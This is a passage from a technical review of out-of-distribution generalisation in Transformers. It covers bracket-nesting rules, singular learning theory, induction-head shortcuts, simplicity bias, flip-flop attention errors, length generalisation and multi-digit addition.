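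This does not explain why three-layer models learned nesting less consistently than two-layer ones, or the effect of weight decay, which might be expected to favour the same rule at every depth. The number of attention heads made no significant difference.

Changing only the seed for the initial weights, or only the seed for the data order, also changed OOD accuracy, often by at least 10 percentage points and in the most extreme cases by more than 90. The two seeds had similar effects.

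The researchers found the same kind of split in 79 language models trained to turn English statements into questions. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main auxiliary. Both rules turn "My dog does like the birds that do sing" into "Does my dog like the birds that do sing?", because the first auxiliary is also the main one. For "My dog who doesn't bark does sleep", a model using the first rule starts the question with "Doesn't", while one using the second starts it with "Does".

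The 79 models were trained only on sentences of the first kind. All had six layers and about 19 million parameters, and they differed essentially only in their random seeds. All scored perfectly on the first kind, but on the second kind they formed two clusters, one for each rule.

### Predicting the rule from attention

Li and colleagues then tried to predict which rule a model would follow without giving it any unfamiliar input. At the end of each bracket string, where the model produces its answer, they recorded how much attention each head gave to each bracket.

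A position is a violation if the string up to that point has more closing than opening brackets. In `())(()`, only the third position is a violation. The researchers call a head hierarchical if its attention weights cleanly separate violations from other positions on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both.

Among the two- and three-layer models with at least one hierarchical head, 96% rejected more than half of the OOD test strings. But 32% of the models that rejected more than half had no such head.

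Part of this success comes from information a researcher already has. Li and colleagues measured how often a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen other model, with 0.5 being chance. A predictor based on hierarchical heads scored 0.85 on held-out models, but one based only on depth, width and weight decay scored 0.95. The heads were more useful for combinations of depth and weight decay absent from the predictor's training data, where the head-based predictor scored 0.73 and the settings-based one scored 0.54.

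The question-formation models are a cleaner test because they all have the same settings. The researchers looked for an attention head in the first three layers that gave more than a fifth of its attention to the main auxiliary. Whether a model had such a head predicted which rule it followed, with a score of 0.76.

### Why the prediction is not a causal explanation

To test whether hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, Li and colleagues replaced the attention weights in every head with equal weights and measured how the bracket models' answers changed.

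The effect of the change depended on the kind of hierarchical head. Some heads always attended mainly to violations, and models with such heads on the test strings became less likely to follow the nesting rule. A much more common kind attended to violations if the last position was a violation, and to the other positions if it wasn't. Models with these heads became more likely to follow the nesting rule, so the attention pattern had been making them less likely to follow it, even though the pattern predicted that they would.

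Changing one head at a time gave weaker effects in the same directions. In the question-formation models, removing the attention pattern of the corresponding heads changed OOD accuracy by less than one percentage point on average.

A pattern can predict a rule without producing it if both have a common cause. A network needs something like a running count to separate violations from other positions, and other parts of the network can use the same count to check the nesting. Li and colleagues similarly suggest that the more common heads may be a side effect of learning the nesting rule, or may malfunction on unfamiliar strings.

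Experiments on in-distribution strings alone would not have revealed this. Equalising the attention weights lowered accuracy on these strings by only 0.6% on average, and the size of that drop correlated only weakly (0.24) with the change on OOD strings.

### Which solution takes up more of the weight space?

Attention can help predict which rule a model learned, but it doesn't explain why training led to that rule. One possible explanation comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) applies this theory to the bracket task.

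If we choose a network's weights at random from the Bayesian posterior, which favours settings that predict the training data well, the probability of getting the nesting rule is the total posterior probability of all the settings that implement it. A rule that works under many small variations of the weights therefore has an advantage over one that needs precise weights, even if both have the same minimum loss.

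The local learning coefficient, λ, measures this precision. Around a minimum, there is a region of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at the minimum. When ε is small, halving it shrinks the region's volume by a factor of about 2^λ.

For a network with a single weight w and a loss of w², the region runs from −√ε to √ε. Halving ε shrinks it by a factor of √2, so λ = 1/2. A second weight that adds its own squared term to the loss raises λ to 1, while a weight with no effect on the loss leaves λ unchanged. For a single weight with a loss of w⁴, which is flatter near its minimum, λ is 1/4.

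Let L_A and L_B be the losses of two solutions after n training examples. The theory gives, up to smaller terms,

log [P(A) / P(B)] ≈ n × (L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) × log n

with natural logarithms, so the result is in nats. Suppose that n = 1,000,000, the losses are equal and λ_B exceeds λ_A by 2. The log odds in favour of A are then 2 × 13.8, or about 28 nats, which means odds of about a trillion to one.

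The first term grows much faster with n than the second. If B's loss is lower by 28 / 1,000,000, or about 0.00003 nats per example, the two terms cancel. If B's loss is lower by more than that, B is the more probable solution, despite its higher coefficient.

Equal accuracy is too coarse a measure to show that two losses are this close. A model that gets 1% of the bracket strings wrong has an average loss of at least 0.01 × ln 2, or about 0.007 nats, which is around 250 times the difference that would reverse the odds. Wang and Murfet treat both rules as having zero training loss, although a network with a softmax output can only approach zero on this task.

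The formula also describes the posterior rather than the results of gradient training. To apply it to trained networks, Wang and Murfet assume that gradient descent tends to find solutions with high posterior probability. They cite some theoretical and empirical support for this assumption but call it a hypothesis.

The bracket models are evidence that training does not literally sample from the posterior, unless the two rules' coefficients are almost equal. With 200,000 distinct strings and equal losses, a difference of 2 in the coefficients would give odds of 40 billion to one in favour of the rule with the lower coefficient. Nearly every run with the same settings should then follow the same rule, but three-layer models that differ only in their seeds follow different ones. It may still be true that raising a rule's coefficient makes training less likely to find it.

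### Changing the rule with examples that fit both

Wang and Murfet tested this weaker claim by changing the mix of training strings. They first estimated, for each of 1,024 training strings, how giving that string more weight would change the coefficient of each solution. They compared the three models with the highest OOD accuracy in a group of 30 with the three with the lowest.

The strings with the largest differences included two recognisable kinds:

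- An **almost nested** string is properly nested apart from two extra closing brackets at the end, such as `(()())))`.
- An **almost equal** string has two brackets too many of one type, and its running count is below zero at least as often as above it. An example is `))(())()`.

Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding them gives no direct information about which rule is right. Wang and Murfet generated thousands of each kind and replaced some of the ordinary invalid strings with them. They then trained 100 new models on each version of the data.

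| Training data | Mean OOD accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More almost nested strings | 0.004 |
| More almost equal strings | 0.497 |

With more almost nested strings, all 100 models followed the equal-count rule. More almost equal strings moved the models towards the nesting rule, but less completely. Wang and Murfet attribute the stronger effect of almost nested strings to their rarity, since only about 500 in 100,000 random strings are almost nested, compared with 3,700 that are almost equal.

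Both changes had the predicted effect on behaviour, but only one worked by the predicted mechanism. Adding almost nested strings raised the coefficients of the nesting solutions and barely changed those of the equal-count solutions, as predicted. Adding almost equal strings lowered the coefficients of both kinds of solution, and those of the nesting solutions fell more. It had been predicted to raise the coefficients of the equal-count solutions.

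Both results may have a simpler explanation. The two example strings each have three opening and five closing brackets, so they are equally close to passing the equal-count rule. But the almost nested string has only two violations, both at the end, while the almost equal string has violations at seven of its eight positions. If a network looks for violations, the almost nested string will be hard to reject and the almost equal one easy. Adding almost nested strings therefore makes nesting harder to learn, while adding almost equal strings makes it easier.

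This would predict the changes in behaviour without singular learning theory, although the theory's measurements led Wang and Murfet to these strings. Their experiment shows that the mix of training data can determine which of two rules a model follows, even when every example fits both, but it does not establish that the local learning coefficient determines the choice of rule.

### Position shortcuts and induction heads

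The variety of the training data can also determine which solution a model learns. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) analyses a copying task in which a special trigger token appears twice. After the second trigger, the model must predict the token that followed the first.

A model can solve the training task in two ways. One is with an induction head, an attention head that finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token after it. The other is a shortcut based on position, which works because the training sequences have as many filler tokens before the first trigger as between the answer and the second trigger.

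With three filler tokens in each place, the first trigger is at position 4, the answer at position 5 and the second trigger at position 9. A model can find the answer by copying the token at position (9 + 1)/2 = 5, without looking for the first trigger. If a test sequence instead has one filler token in the first place and five in the second, the second trigger is still at position 9, but the answer is at position 3. An induction head still finds the answer, while the shortcut copies the wrong token.

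Kawata and colleagues measure the variety of the training sequences with a "max-sum ratio". If a share q(ℓ) of the sequences has ℓ filler tokens in each place, the ratio is

R = max [q(ℓ)/ℓ] / Σ [q(ℓ)/ℓ]

where the maximum and the sum are over all lengths ℓ in training. If every sequence has the same length, R is 1. If lengths from 3 to 8 are equally common, R is about 0.27, and for lengths from 10 to 15 it is about 0.20. A lower ratio means more variety, and longer sequences lower it even when the range is no wider.

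The ratio compares the strengths of the shortcut and the induction head after the first training step on the attention weights. Inputs of each length strengthen the shortcut for a different pair of positions, such as 9 and 5 or 11 and 6, so the lengths do not reinforce one another. Inputs of every length strengthen the same induction head, because the answer always follows the earlier trigger. But when there are several possible trigger tokens, each strengthens only its own part of the induction head, which weakens the signal in proportion to the number of triggers.

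Kawata and colleagues prove that the model generalises to every arrangement of filler tokens if R is below a constant divided by the number of triggers. It fails on some arrangements if R is above another constant divided by the number of triggers. The theorem gives the scale of the threshold but not its exact value.

With ten triggers and a threshold of exactly 1/10, the training data has to include lengths up to about 12,400 if all lengths from 1 upwards are equally common, but if the shortest length is 10, a range from 10 to 26 is enough.

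The proof covers a simplified one-layer model that takes one large gradient step on each weight matrix. The model's input also includes the identity of the previous token, which a standard Transformer would need an earlier layer to supply. The researchers therefore trained a three-layer Transformer in the ordinary way, with a single trigger. More varied lengths again improved OOD accuracy and made the position error less common, but the transition was less sharp.

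The induction head and the shortcut can both answer every training sequence correctly, whereas in the regression experiments by Raventós and colleagues, the general solution had to fit the training data less well than the alternative.

Wang and Murfet also influenced how induction heads formed in a language model with three million parameters by changing the loss weight of certain tokens, mostly those that complete a pair seen earlier in the text. Giving these tokens no weight almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming, while giving them four times the usual weight made the heads form earlier. The models did not fit the original data equally well, since the one without induction heads had the highest loss.

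### The same loss with different parametrisations

Whether a model generalises can also depend on its parametrisation, meaning how its trainable numbers determine its weights. *One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning* (Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang, 2025) studies a similar copying task with noise. Each sentence ends in a trigger word that also appeared earlier in the sentence, where it was followed by an answer word. The next word is the answer with probability 1 − α and a fixed noise word with probability α. The lowest possible loss is the entropy of this choice, which is 0.72 bits for α = 0.2.

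The researchers trained 13 versions of a one-layer Transformer, and seven of them reached the lowest possible loss. Only two of those seven could also copy words that had never been answers in training.

In both of these models, the researchers fixed the form of the weight matrices and trained only a few numbers. One of these numbers sets how strongly the final trigger attends to whatever followed the same trigger earlier. In the other five models, they trained the full attention matrix, and all five failed on new answer words. In the versions with no restrictions on the trained matrices, the loss on these words even grew during training.

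The experiment's design suggests that the unrestricted models may have used a shortcut. Training included only four answer words, which appeared only after a trigger, so a full attention matrix can learn to attend directly to those four words. The restricted models cannot represent this shortcut because their few trainable numbers apply equally to all answer words.

The restricted models therefore succeed largely because of the restrictions themselves. Still, the comparison shows that a model can match the Bayes predictor's loss exactly either by copying a word because of its context or by copying it because it is one of four familiar answers. Kawata and colleagues' results suggest that more varied answer words might have helped the unrestricted models.

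### Is there a general bias towards simple rules?

Many researchers explain such results by a simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions when several functions fit the data. As evidence, *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) cites earlier findings that gradient descent learns functions of increasing complexity and that most weight settings with near-minimal loss produce simple functions.

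Paren also compared Transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks without attention, on noisy parity problems. The answer depends on whether a hidden half of the input bits contains an odd number of ones, and longer inputs are harder. The Transformers were less affected by noise but learned complex features poorly, even when those features predicted the answer well. The MLPs showed the opposite pattern and improved steadily with more data.

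Paren takes this as a sign that Transformers have the stronger simplicity bias. However, the Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLPs, and only the Transformers used dropout and weight decay, which can themselves make a model fit less noise.

More direct evidence comes from *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), in which Transformers given noisy inputs learned parities of a few bits better than LSTMs did, but failed to learn Boolean functions more generally. Experiments with modified loss functions linked this failure to the Transformers' bias towards simple functions. This bias can therefore help or harm learning, depending on whether the correct function is simple.

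It can also depend on the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A rule's total cost is

(bits to describe the rule) + N × (average excess loss in bits)

where N is the number of training examples. A simple rule has a low fixed cost, but each example adds to the total if the rule predicts imperfectly.

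Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and has an excess loss of 0.1 bits per example. A robust rule takes 1,000 bits and has an excess loss of 0.01 bits per example, while a complex rule takes 5,000 bits and has no excess loss. If we add each rule's description length to its excess loss over all examples, the shortcut has the smallest total up to 10,000 examples, the robust rule from there to 400,000, and the complex rule after that.

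If the complex rule relies on details specific to the training environments, more data first improves OOD behaviour and then worsens it. Marty and colleagues tested this on images of digits. The digit's shape was a robust clue to the label, its colour was a simple but unreliable one, and small watermarks were a complex clue specific to each environment. As the amount of data increased, the features the networks used changed in the order the theory predicts.

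As with the posterior odds for the bracket rules, differences in loss eventually outweigh differences in complexity, and complexity determines which rule the model follows only when the losses are equal. To predict a model's behaviour this way, researchers need to know in advance which rule is simpler for that model.

This is hard because, as Paren notes, there is no agreed definition of "simple". Some researchers count the straight pieces of a classifier's decision boundary, while others measure the length of the shortest program or the size of the smallest network that can learn the function. These measures often agree but can differ. The equal-count rule seems simpler than the nesting rule by any of them, yet weight decay moved two-layer models towards the nesting rule. Li and colleagues infer that the simplest rule depends on the model's settings.

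The architecture matters too. Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs on the bracket task, and each rejected more than 60% of the OOD test strings, so none learned the equal-count rule that many Transformers did.

The optimiser can also change the bias. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) finds that sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, has a weaker simplicity bias than ordinary gradient descent when used to train Transformers.

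Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, changed the bias by replacing the Transformer's fixed nonlinear functions, such as the softmax in attention, with curves fitted to a particular task. They then froze the curves and trained new models from scratch. On arithmetic, copying and similar tasks, these models learned faster, varied less between seeds and often generalised better. For copying sequences longer than those in training, however, the researchers had fitted the curves using some longer sequences, so part of the improvement came from information about the OOD inputs.

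Most of these designs helped only on the task they were made for or on closely related ones, and many did worse than a standard Transformer on other tasks. This is evidence that no single bias suits every task. On English text and code, the redesigned models improved only slightly on the standard Transformer, and designs fitted to one dataset worked about as well on the others. One shared bias may therefore suit English text and code well, even though it suits arithmetic poorly.

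## Why do nearly perfect models fail on rare and longer inputs?

The bracket strings fitted two rules, so models could give different answers on strings that never occurred in training. But models can also fail when only one rule fits the data and every test string could have occurred in training. This happens when the correct rule and a flawed version of it give different answers only on very rare strings.

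### One bit of memory

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, test whether a model can remember a single bit. A flip-flop string alternates instructions and bits. After w ("write"), the next bit goes into memory. After i ("ignore"), the next bit has no effect. After r ("read"), the next bit must equal the one in memory. For example, in

`w 1 i 0 w 0 i 1 i 1 r 0`

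the final bit has to be 0, because the most recent write stored a 0.

In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues used strings of 512 tokens, or 256 instructions, starting with a write and ending with a read. In training, 80% of the other instructions were "ignore", 10% were "write" and 10% were "read". The models had to predict only the bits after reads. The preceding tokens fully determine these bits, so the lowest possible loss is zero. Liu and colleagues then tested the models on sparse strings, with 98% "ignore" instructions, and dense strings, with only 10%. In both cases, the rest were split equally between writes and reads.

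The baseline Transformer had six layers and 19 million parameters, and each run used 160,000 newly generated strings. Every Transformer that converged scored 100% on a test set of 26,508 reads from the training distribution, but most made occasional errors on the sparse and dense strings.

The error rate varied widely between seeds, whether the seed changed the initial weights or the training strings. It also rose and fell between checkpoints of a single run, even while the in-distribution curve was flat. An LSTM with 133,000 parameters, trained on a twentieth as many strings, made no errors in any of 100 runs. Liu and colleagues prove that a two-layer Transformer can represent the correct rule, so the Transformers didn't fail for lack of capacity.

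### Why the in-distribution score hides the errors

Away from the start of a string, the last write is more than 100 instructions back if none of the previous 100 instructions was a write. This happens with probability of about 0.00003 (0.9¹⁰⁰) in training and about 0.37 (0.99¹⁰⁰) in the sparse test.

We can use these probabilities to estimate how many such reads each data set contains, accounting for the start of each string, where a gap that long is impossible.

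| Data set | Reads | Expected reads with a gap over 100 | Expected reads with a gap over 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution test | 26,508 | 0.4 | almost 0 |
| Whole training run | about 4.2 million | 70 | 0.0007 |
| Sparse test | 353,875 | 93,000 | 21,000 |

The in-distribution test therefore probably contains no read with a gap over 100, while about a quarter of the reads in the sparse test have one. About 6% of the sparse reads have a gap longer than any that is likely to have appeared in the model's training data.

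The training loss provides almost as little information about these reads. A loss of 10 bits on each of the 70 long-gap reads in training would raise the average loss per read by less than 0.0002 bits. This is the bound E/m again, with m about 1 in 60,000. Even the perfect test score is weaker evidence than it seems, since a model that gets one read in 9,000 wrong has about a 5% chance of making no errors in 26,508 reads.

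Dense strings are rare because they contain about 115 writes, while a training string contains about 26, with a standard deviation of about 5. The last write in a dense string is usually close, but there are many more earlier writes to confuse it with.

Because some strings are rare, errors on them go unnoticed and training does little to correct them. But an LSTM trained on even fewer rare strings does not make these errors, so rarity doesn't explain why a Transformer does.

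### Attention spreads out over longer inputs

To answer a read, an attention head could give nearly all its weight to the most recent write. But softmax gives every position some weight. If the right position's score is higher than each of the other T − 1 scores by g, its weight is

1 / (1 + (T − 1) × e^(−g))

With g = 7, the attention weight is 92% for 100 positions, 52% for 1,000 and 10% for 10,000. To keep it constant, g has to grow by about 2.3 whenever the length grows tenfold, but after training, the model's fixed parameters limit how large g can be. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) calls this effect dispersion and proves that if the scores stay within fixed limits, the entropy of softmax attention, divided by its maximum at that length, approaches 1 as the length grows.

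Dispersion does not always cause errors. Liu and colleagues point out that a network can make ignored tokens contribute nothing to the head's output, however much weight they receive. Only earlier writes then interfere with the most recent one, so dense strings, which contain more writes, are harder.

Suppose each earlier write gets e^(−3), or about 5%, of the weight of the most recent one, and the head outputs whichever bit has more total weight. The head makes an error only if the earlier writes with the wrong bit outnumber those with the right bit by at least 21. With 25 earlier writes, the chance of this is about one in 100,000, so the head would probably pass the in-distribution test. With 114 earlier writes, as at the end of a typical dense string, the chance is about one in 40.

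Dispersion can also make the probabilities worse without changing the most probable answer. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the input lists some of the tokens in a vocabulary and the model has to give equal probability to all the missing ones. The paper's simplified one-layer model gives every token in an input of length s the same attention weight, 1/s.

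Each token in the input lowers its own score, but averaging over s tokens dilutes this effect. Zsámboki and colleagues prove that if missing tokens score more than C higher than present ones at lengths 1 and 2, and a further balance condition holds, then missing tokens score more than 2C/s higher at length s. With C = 10, the guaranteed margin falls to 1 at length 20. The missing tokens still rank first, but a present token could have more than a third of the probability of a missing one.

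### Which write came last?

Two writes of the same bit look identical except for their positions, so the head also needs a way to prefer the later one. In the construction that Liu and colleagues use for strings of T tokens, the score of the token at position j is proportional to

(1 if the token belongs to a write) + j/T

The first term raises the score of writes, and the second raises the score of recent tokens. Within T tokens, the second term never outweighs the first, so the most recent write always has the highest score. In a longer string, an ignored token more than T positions after the last write has a higher score than the write.

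A weaker bias toward recent tokens would delay this failure, but it would also make neighbouring writes harder to tell apart. Such a head therefore has to trade accuracy on sparse strings against accuracy on dense ones. Liu and colleagues observed a trade-off like this when training on more data reduced errors on sparse strings but increased them on dense ones.

They also prove that no such preference works at every length unless one quantity, a, is exactly zero. In a one-layer model whose position encoding is proportional to the position, the score that position i gives to position j contains the term a × i × j, where a depends on the weights. If a is positive, the final position's score for itself grows with the square of the length, so it eventually exceeds the score of a write at the start. If a is negative, a recent write eventually scores lower than one at the start. With a = 0.0001,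 the term for two positions near the end is about 1 at length 100, but about 100 at length 1,000.

Training on short strings can make *a* small but not zero. In a one-layer model trained on strings of length 500 and tested on strings longer than 800, Liu and colleagues saw attention shift from the last write to recent tokens that contained no information.

This is also why sharper attention doesn't fully fix the problem. When Liu and colleagues penalised spread-out attention, errors fell by about a factor of ten, but some heads then concentrated their attention on the wrong write instruction. The analysis covers idealised single heads, and they don't claim to have traced the errors of their six-layer models to either mechanism.

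### Better data or a different attention mechanism

Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 Transformers, varying the size, optimiser, position encoding and regularisation. Some changes reduced errors a hundredfold, but none eliminated them reliably. Adding sparse and dense strings to the training data worked much better than anything else, and 6 of 25 models trained this way made no detectable errors. However, this approach removes the need to generalise and requires knowing in advance which rare inputs matter.

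*TRA* (Opper, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) changed the attention mechanism instead. In threshold relative attention, a head first discards every position whose content score is zero or below, then measures distance by counting only the remaining positions. If a head discards everything except writes, the last write is always the nearest remaining position, whether 5 or 500 ignored tokens follow it. This removes both the dilution and the conflict between content and distance.

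They compared this design with eight others, using four-layer models and four seeds each. All nine designs scored 100% on new strings from the training distribution. The table gives the average percentage of strings on which a model answered every read correctly.

| Design | Dense strings | Sparse strings |
|---|---|---|
| No position encoding | 0.15 | 99.97 |
| Learned vector for each position | 27.4 | 90.6 |
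| Learned bias for each distance | 41.2 | 70.5 |
| Rotary encoding, common in language models | 100 | 72.8 |
| Random, increasing position labels | 12.6 | 86.9 |
| Forgetting Transformer, which discounts older tokens | 100 | 93.4 |
| Differential Transformer, which subtracts a second attention pattern | 100 | 77.8 |
| Contextual encoding, which counts positions by content | 100 | 95.1 |
| Threshold relative attention | 100 | 100 |

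The in-distribution score therefore does not predict which of these designs will do well on either kind of rare string. The two columns are not directly comparable, because a dense string has about 115 reads and a sparse one has three or four. If errors were independent, the model without position encoding would get only about 5% of reads wrong on dense strings, while the rotary model would get about 9% wrong on sparse ones.

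*PaTH Attention* (2025) lets the tokens between two positions change how well those positions match, so a new write can cancel the match with an older one. A one-layer PaTH model had an error rate of 0.0001% on sparse strings and 0% on dense ones. The rotary baseline's error rate was 40.3% on sparse strings, but it already got 6.9% of reads wrong on the training distribution. Much of the difference may therefore come from the baseline's failure to learn the training task, unlike in the comparison by Opper and colleagues.

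To reduce dispersion, Vasylenko and colleagues replace softmax with entmax, which can give irrelevant positions a weight of exactly zero. In sparsemax, its simplest version, each weight is the score minus a threshold, or zero if that is negative, with the threshold chosen so that the weights add up to one. If one position scores 3 and all the others score 0, the threshold is 2 and that position gets all the weight, however many others there are. Softmax would give it about 17% if there were 100 others.

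Small models trained on sequences of 64 tokens were tested on longer ones. On a task of looking up values by their keys, a version of entmax that adjusts its sharpness to the input length was still 95.3% accurate at about 65,000 tokens, compared with 3.0% for softmax. On sorting, however, every method scored zero at eight times the training length. On copying, softmax scored 85.5% at 64 times the training length, almost the same as the length-adjusted entmax, while entmax with fixed sharpness scored zero. Preventing dispersion therefore helps with some tasks but isn't sufficient for all.

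Results from language models support the same conclusion. *Threshold Differential Attention for Sink-Free, Ultra-Sparse, and Non-Dispersive Language Modeling* (Huang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents a mechanism that provably avoids dispersion under certain assumptions about noise in the scores. In tests of models with 162 million parameters, the model using this mechanism still found a short number hidden in 4,000 tokens of irrelevant text in only 15 of 100 trials, compared with 6 for softmax.

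### Which algorithms work at any length?

The flip-flop tests kept the length fixed. If the test inputs are longer than any training input, the training loss does not constrain the answers. The fractional posterior that Cannella and colleagues derived predicts these answers only for a Transformer with neither position encodings nor a causal mask.

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, ask on which tasks an idealised learner would generalise to longer inputs. For each length n, this learner picks one of the simplest Transformers that can take n tokens and that give the right output on every input of up to n/2 tokens. The measure of complexity includes the numbers of layers and heads, the size and numerical precision of the weights, and a penalty for attending to a distant position merely because of where that position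 is.

They prove that if one algorithm of a certain kind solves the task at every length, then for all large enough n the learner's choice is also correct on inputs of up to n tokens. The algorithm may use positions only by distinguishing them periodically, for example as odd and even, or by referring to nearby positions, such as the previous token.

The proof relies on the fact that only finitely many algorithms are below a given complexity. Each incorrect one makes its first error at some finite length. Once the training inputs are long enough to include all these first errors, only correct algorithms are left. The theorem doesn't specify how long that is.

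To find out which tasks qualify, Huang and colleagues use C-RASP, a small programming language. A C-RASP program can count the positions so far that meet a condition, add and compare counts, and combine true-or-false results. The nesting rule for brackets is a simple example:

1. At each position, count the opening and the closing brackets so far.
2. Mark the position as a violation if there are more closing than opening brackets.
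3. At the end, accept the string if there are no violations and the two counts are equal.

Nothing in this program depends on the length of the string.

| A qualifying algorithm exists | No qualifying algorithm exists |
|---|---|
| Deciding which of two symbols is more common | Deciding whether the number of ones is odd |
| Checking nested brackets of one type | Finding the last symbol that is not a filler |
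| Recognising aⁿbⁿcⁿ | Adding two n-digit numbers |
| Copying a string without repeated symbols | Copying an arbitrary string |

Finding the last symbol that is not a filler is a simplified version of the flip-flop task. Symbol counts do not show which symbol came last, and looking at nearby positions covers only a fixed distance. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) attributes the persistent flip-flop errors to these limits. The explanation is plausible but indirect, because the theory concerns strings longer than those in training, whereas Liu and colleagues tested strings of the training length. The theory could still apply if the longest gap that is common in training acts like a length limit.

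For copying and addition, the proof limits how much information the second half of an input can receive from the first. In a qualifying algorithm, a first half of N symbols can pass on at most C × log N bits, where C does not depend on N. But copying an arbitrary string of N bits requires all N. With N = 1,000, the limit is about 10C bits, so a complex enough algorithm could still copy the string, but for any fixed C, copying fails once the string is long enough.

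A string without repeated symbols avoids this problem, because an induction head can copy it one symbol at a time.

Huang and colleagues found C-RASP programs for 13 of 17 regular languages and proved that none exists for the other four. They then trained Transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of 101 to 150. The Transformers generalised to the longer inputs on the 13 languages but not on the other four, and the results on eight algorithmic tasks also matched the theory. But the researchers chose the training settings partly by performance at lengths of up to 100, so the successes show that length generalisation is possible with suitable settings, not that it is typical.

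The theory also assumes a perfect fit to every short input, leaves out how training finds a solution, and covers only models with a learned vector for each position or no position encoding. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes a successor, C\*-RASP, with a similar guarantee. This guarantee allows vocabularies to grow as well as input lengths, but it still applies only to an idealised learner, not to ordinary training.

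A different attention mechanism can help a model generalise to longer inputs even where the theory does not guarantee it. In experiments by Opper and colleagues, a model with threshold relative attention copied strings of 200 to 300 symbols from an alphabet of ten with 98% accuracy after training on strings of at most 50 symbols. None of the other eight designs exceeded 4%.

### Adding 100-digit numbers

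Addition is outside the guaranteed class when the numbers appear in their usual form, but rewriting the problem can make it easier. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained a Transformer with 25 million parameters on sums of numbers with up to 40 digits. Their best model added 100-digit numbers with more than 98% accuracy. The method has four parts:

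- **Reversed digits.** The units come first, so each digit of the answer depends only on two digits and the carry from the step before.
- **Index hints.** A label precedes each digit, so that 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1 (shown here without the reversal). The model can find matching digits by their label, much as an induction head would, instead of by counting positions.
- **Randomised positions.** In training, the model receives increasing position numbers drawn from a range larger than the longest test input needs, so large position numbers are not new to it.
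- **FIRE encoding.** The attention bias depends on the distance between two tokens relative to the current position, on a logarithmic scale. This ratio stays between 0 and 1 at any length.

With three other position encodings, even the best of ten runs got noticeably worse beyond 60 digits. Without index hints, no encoding generalised, and some models did badly even on 40-digit sums. A position encoding therefore helps only if the model can also match the corresponding digits.

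The 98% comes from the best of ten runs. All ten used the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights. All reached a training loss close to zero and perfect accuracy on familiar lengths, but their accuracy on longer sums varied greatly between runs and also fluctuated between checkpoints. In a second experiment with three sets of initial weights and five data orders, changing only the order had a large effect for some initial weights and little for others.

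Part of this spread may arise because Zhou and colleagues count an answer as correct only if every digit is right. Apart from two runs with almost no correct answers, over 90% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit. If errors are independent, a model that gets 0.1% of digits wrong adds 100-digit numbers correctly about 90% of the time, while one that gets 1% wrong does so about 37% of the time. Small differences in how precisely the models learned the same method could therefore produce large differences in accuracy. This can't explain the two runs that failed almost completely.

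Like the flip-flop models, Transformers trained to add 10-digit numbers without hints failed to find the right position. Their typical error on 11-digit sums was to use a digit next to the correct one. Carrying does not seem to be the main difficulty, since errors were about equally common with and without a carry.

### Taxi routes with detours

Rare inputs also matter when a model's own output becomes its next input, because one unusual step can lead to a prompt that never occurs in training. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained Transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. When given a start and a destination, the models chose a legal next turn almost 100% of the time, and nearly all their routes were valid.

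The researchers then occasionally replaced the model's chosen turn with another legal one and let the model continue. For a model trained on shortest paths, a 1% chance of a detour at each turn reduced the share of valid routes to about two-thirds. On a route of 40 turns, the chance of no detour is 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%. If the routes were about that long, almost any detour made the model fail.

A detour usually takes the taxi off every shortest path between the start and the destination. The resulting prompt has zero probability under the training distribution, so the model can have a near-minimal loss without learning to recover. Random walks can include any legal sequence of turns, and a model trained on them completed nearly all its routes despite the same detours, even though its training routes were much less efficient.

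As with the flip-flop strings, training data that covered the unusual cases made the model far more reliable. But the random-walk data set was also many times larger than the shortest-path one, so the comparison does not separate the effect of more varied routes from the effect of more routes.

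## Does training longer improve or damage behaviour outside the training distribution?

Longer training can improve or damage a model's behaviour outside the training distribution, even after its accuracy within it has stopped changing. Behaviour tends to improve when the general rule fits the training data as well as any other solution, and to get worse when memorising the training tasks gives a lower loss than the general rule does. Some recent experiments don't fit this pattern.

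### Stopping too early

Researchers often stop training when results on held-out data from the training distribution no longer improve. *The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) showed that these results can be a misleading guide to accuracy outside that distribution. In COGS, one of the benchmarks it used, a model translates English sentences into logical formulas, and the test sentences differ systematically from the training sentences. The benchmark's creators had used early stopping and reported a test accuracy of 35%. Running the same code without early stopping raised accuracy to 65%, and further changes, including a different scaling of the embeddings, raised it to 81%. The models compared in the paper all scored 100% on sentences from the training distribution.

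The choice of random seed may account for part of the first improvement. With early stopping, changing the seed in the original code from 1 to 2 cut test accuracy to 2.5%.

On PCFG, a benchmark of instructions for manipulating lists, Csordás and colleagues trained for about 237 epochs, compared with 25 in an earlier study. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65% on longer sequences and from 72% to 87% on new combinations of operations. They credit the longer training, but embedding scaling also mattered. With the earlier study's scaling, their model averaged only 47% on the longer sequences, despite the extra training.

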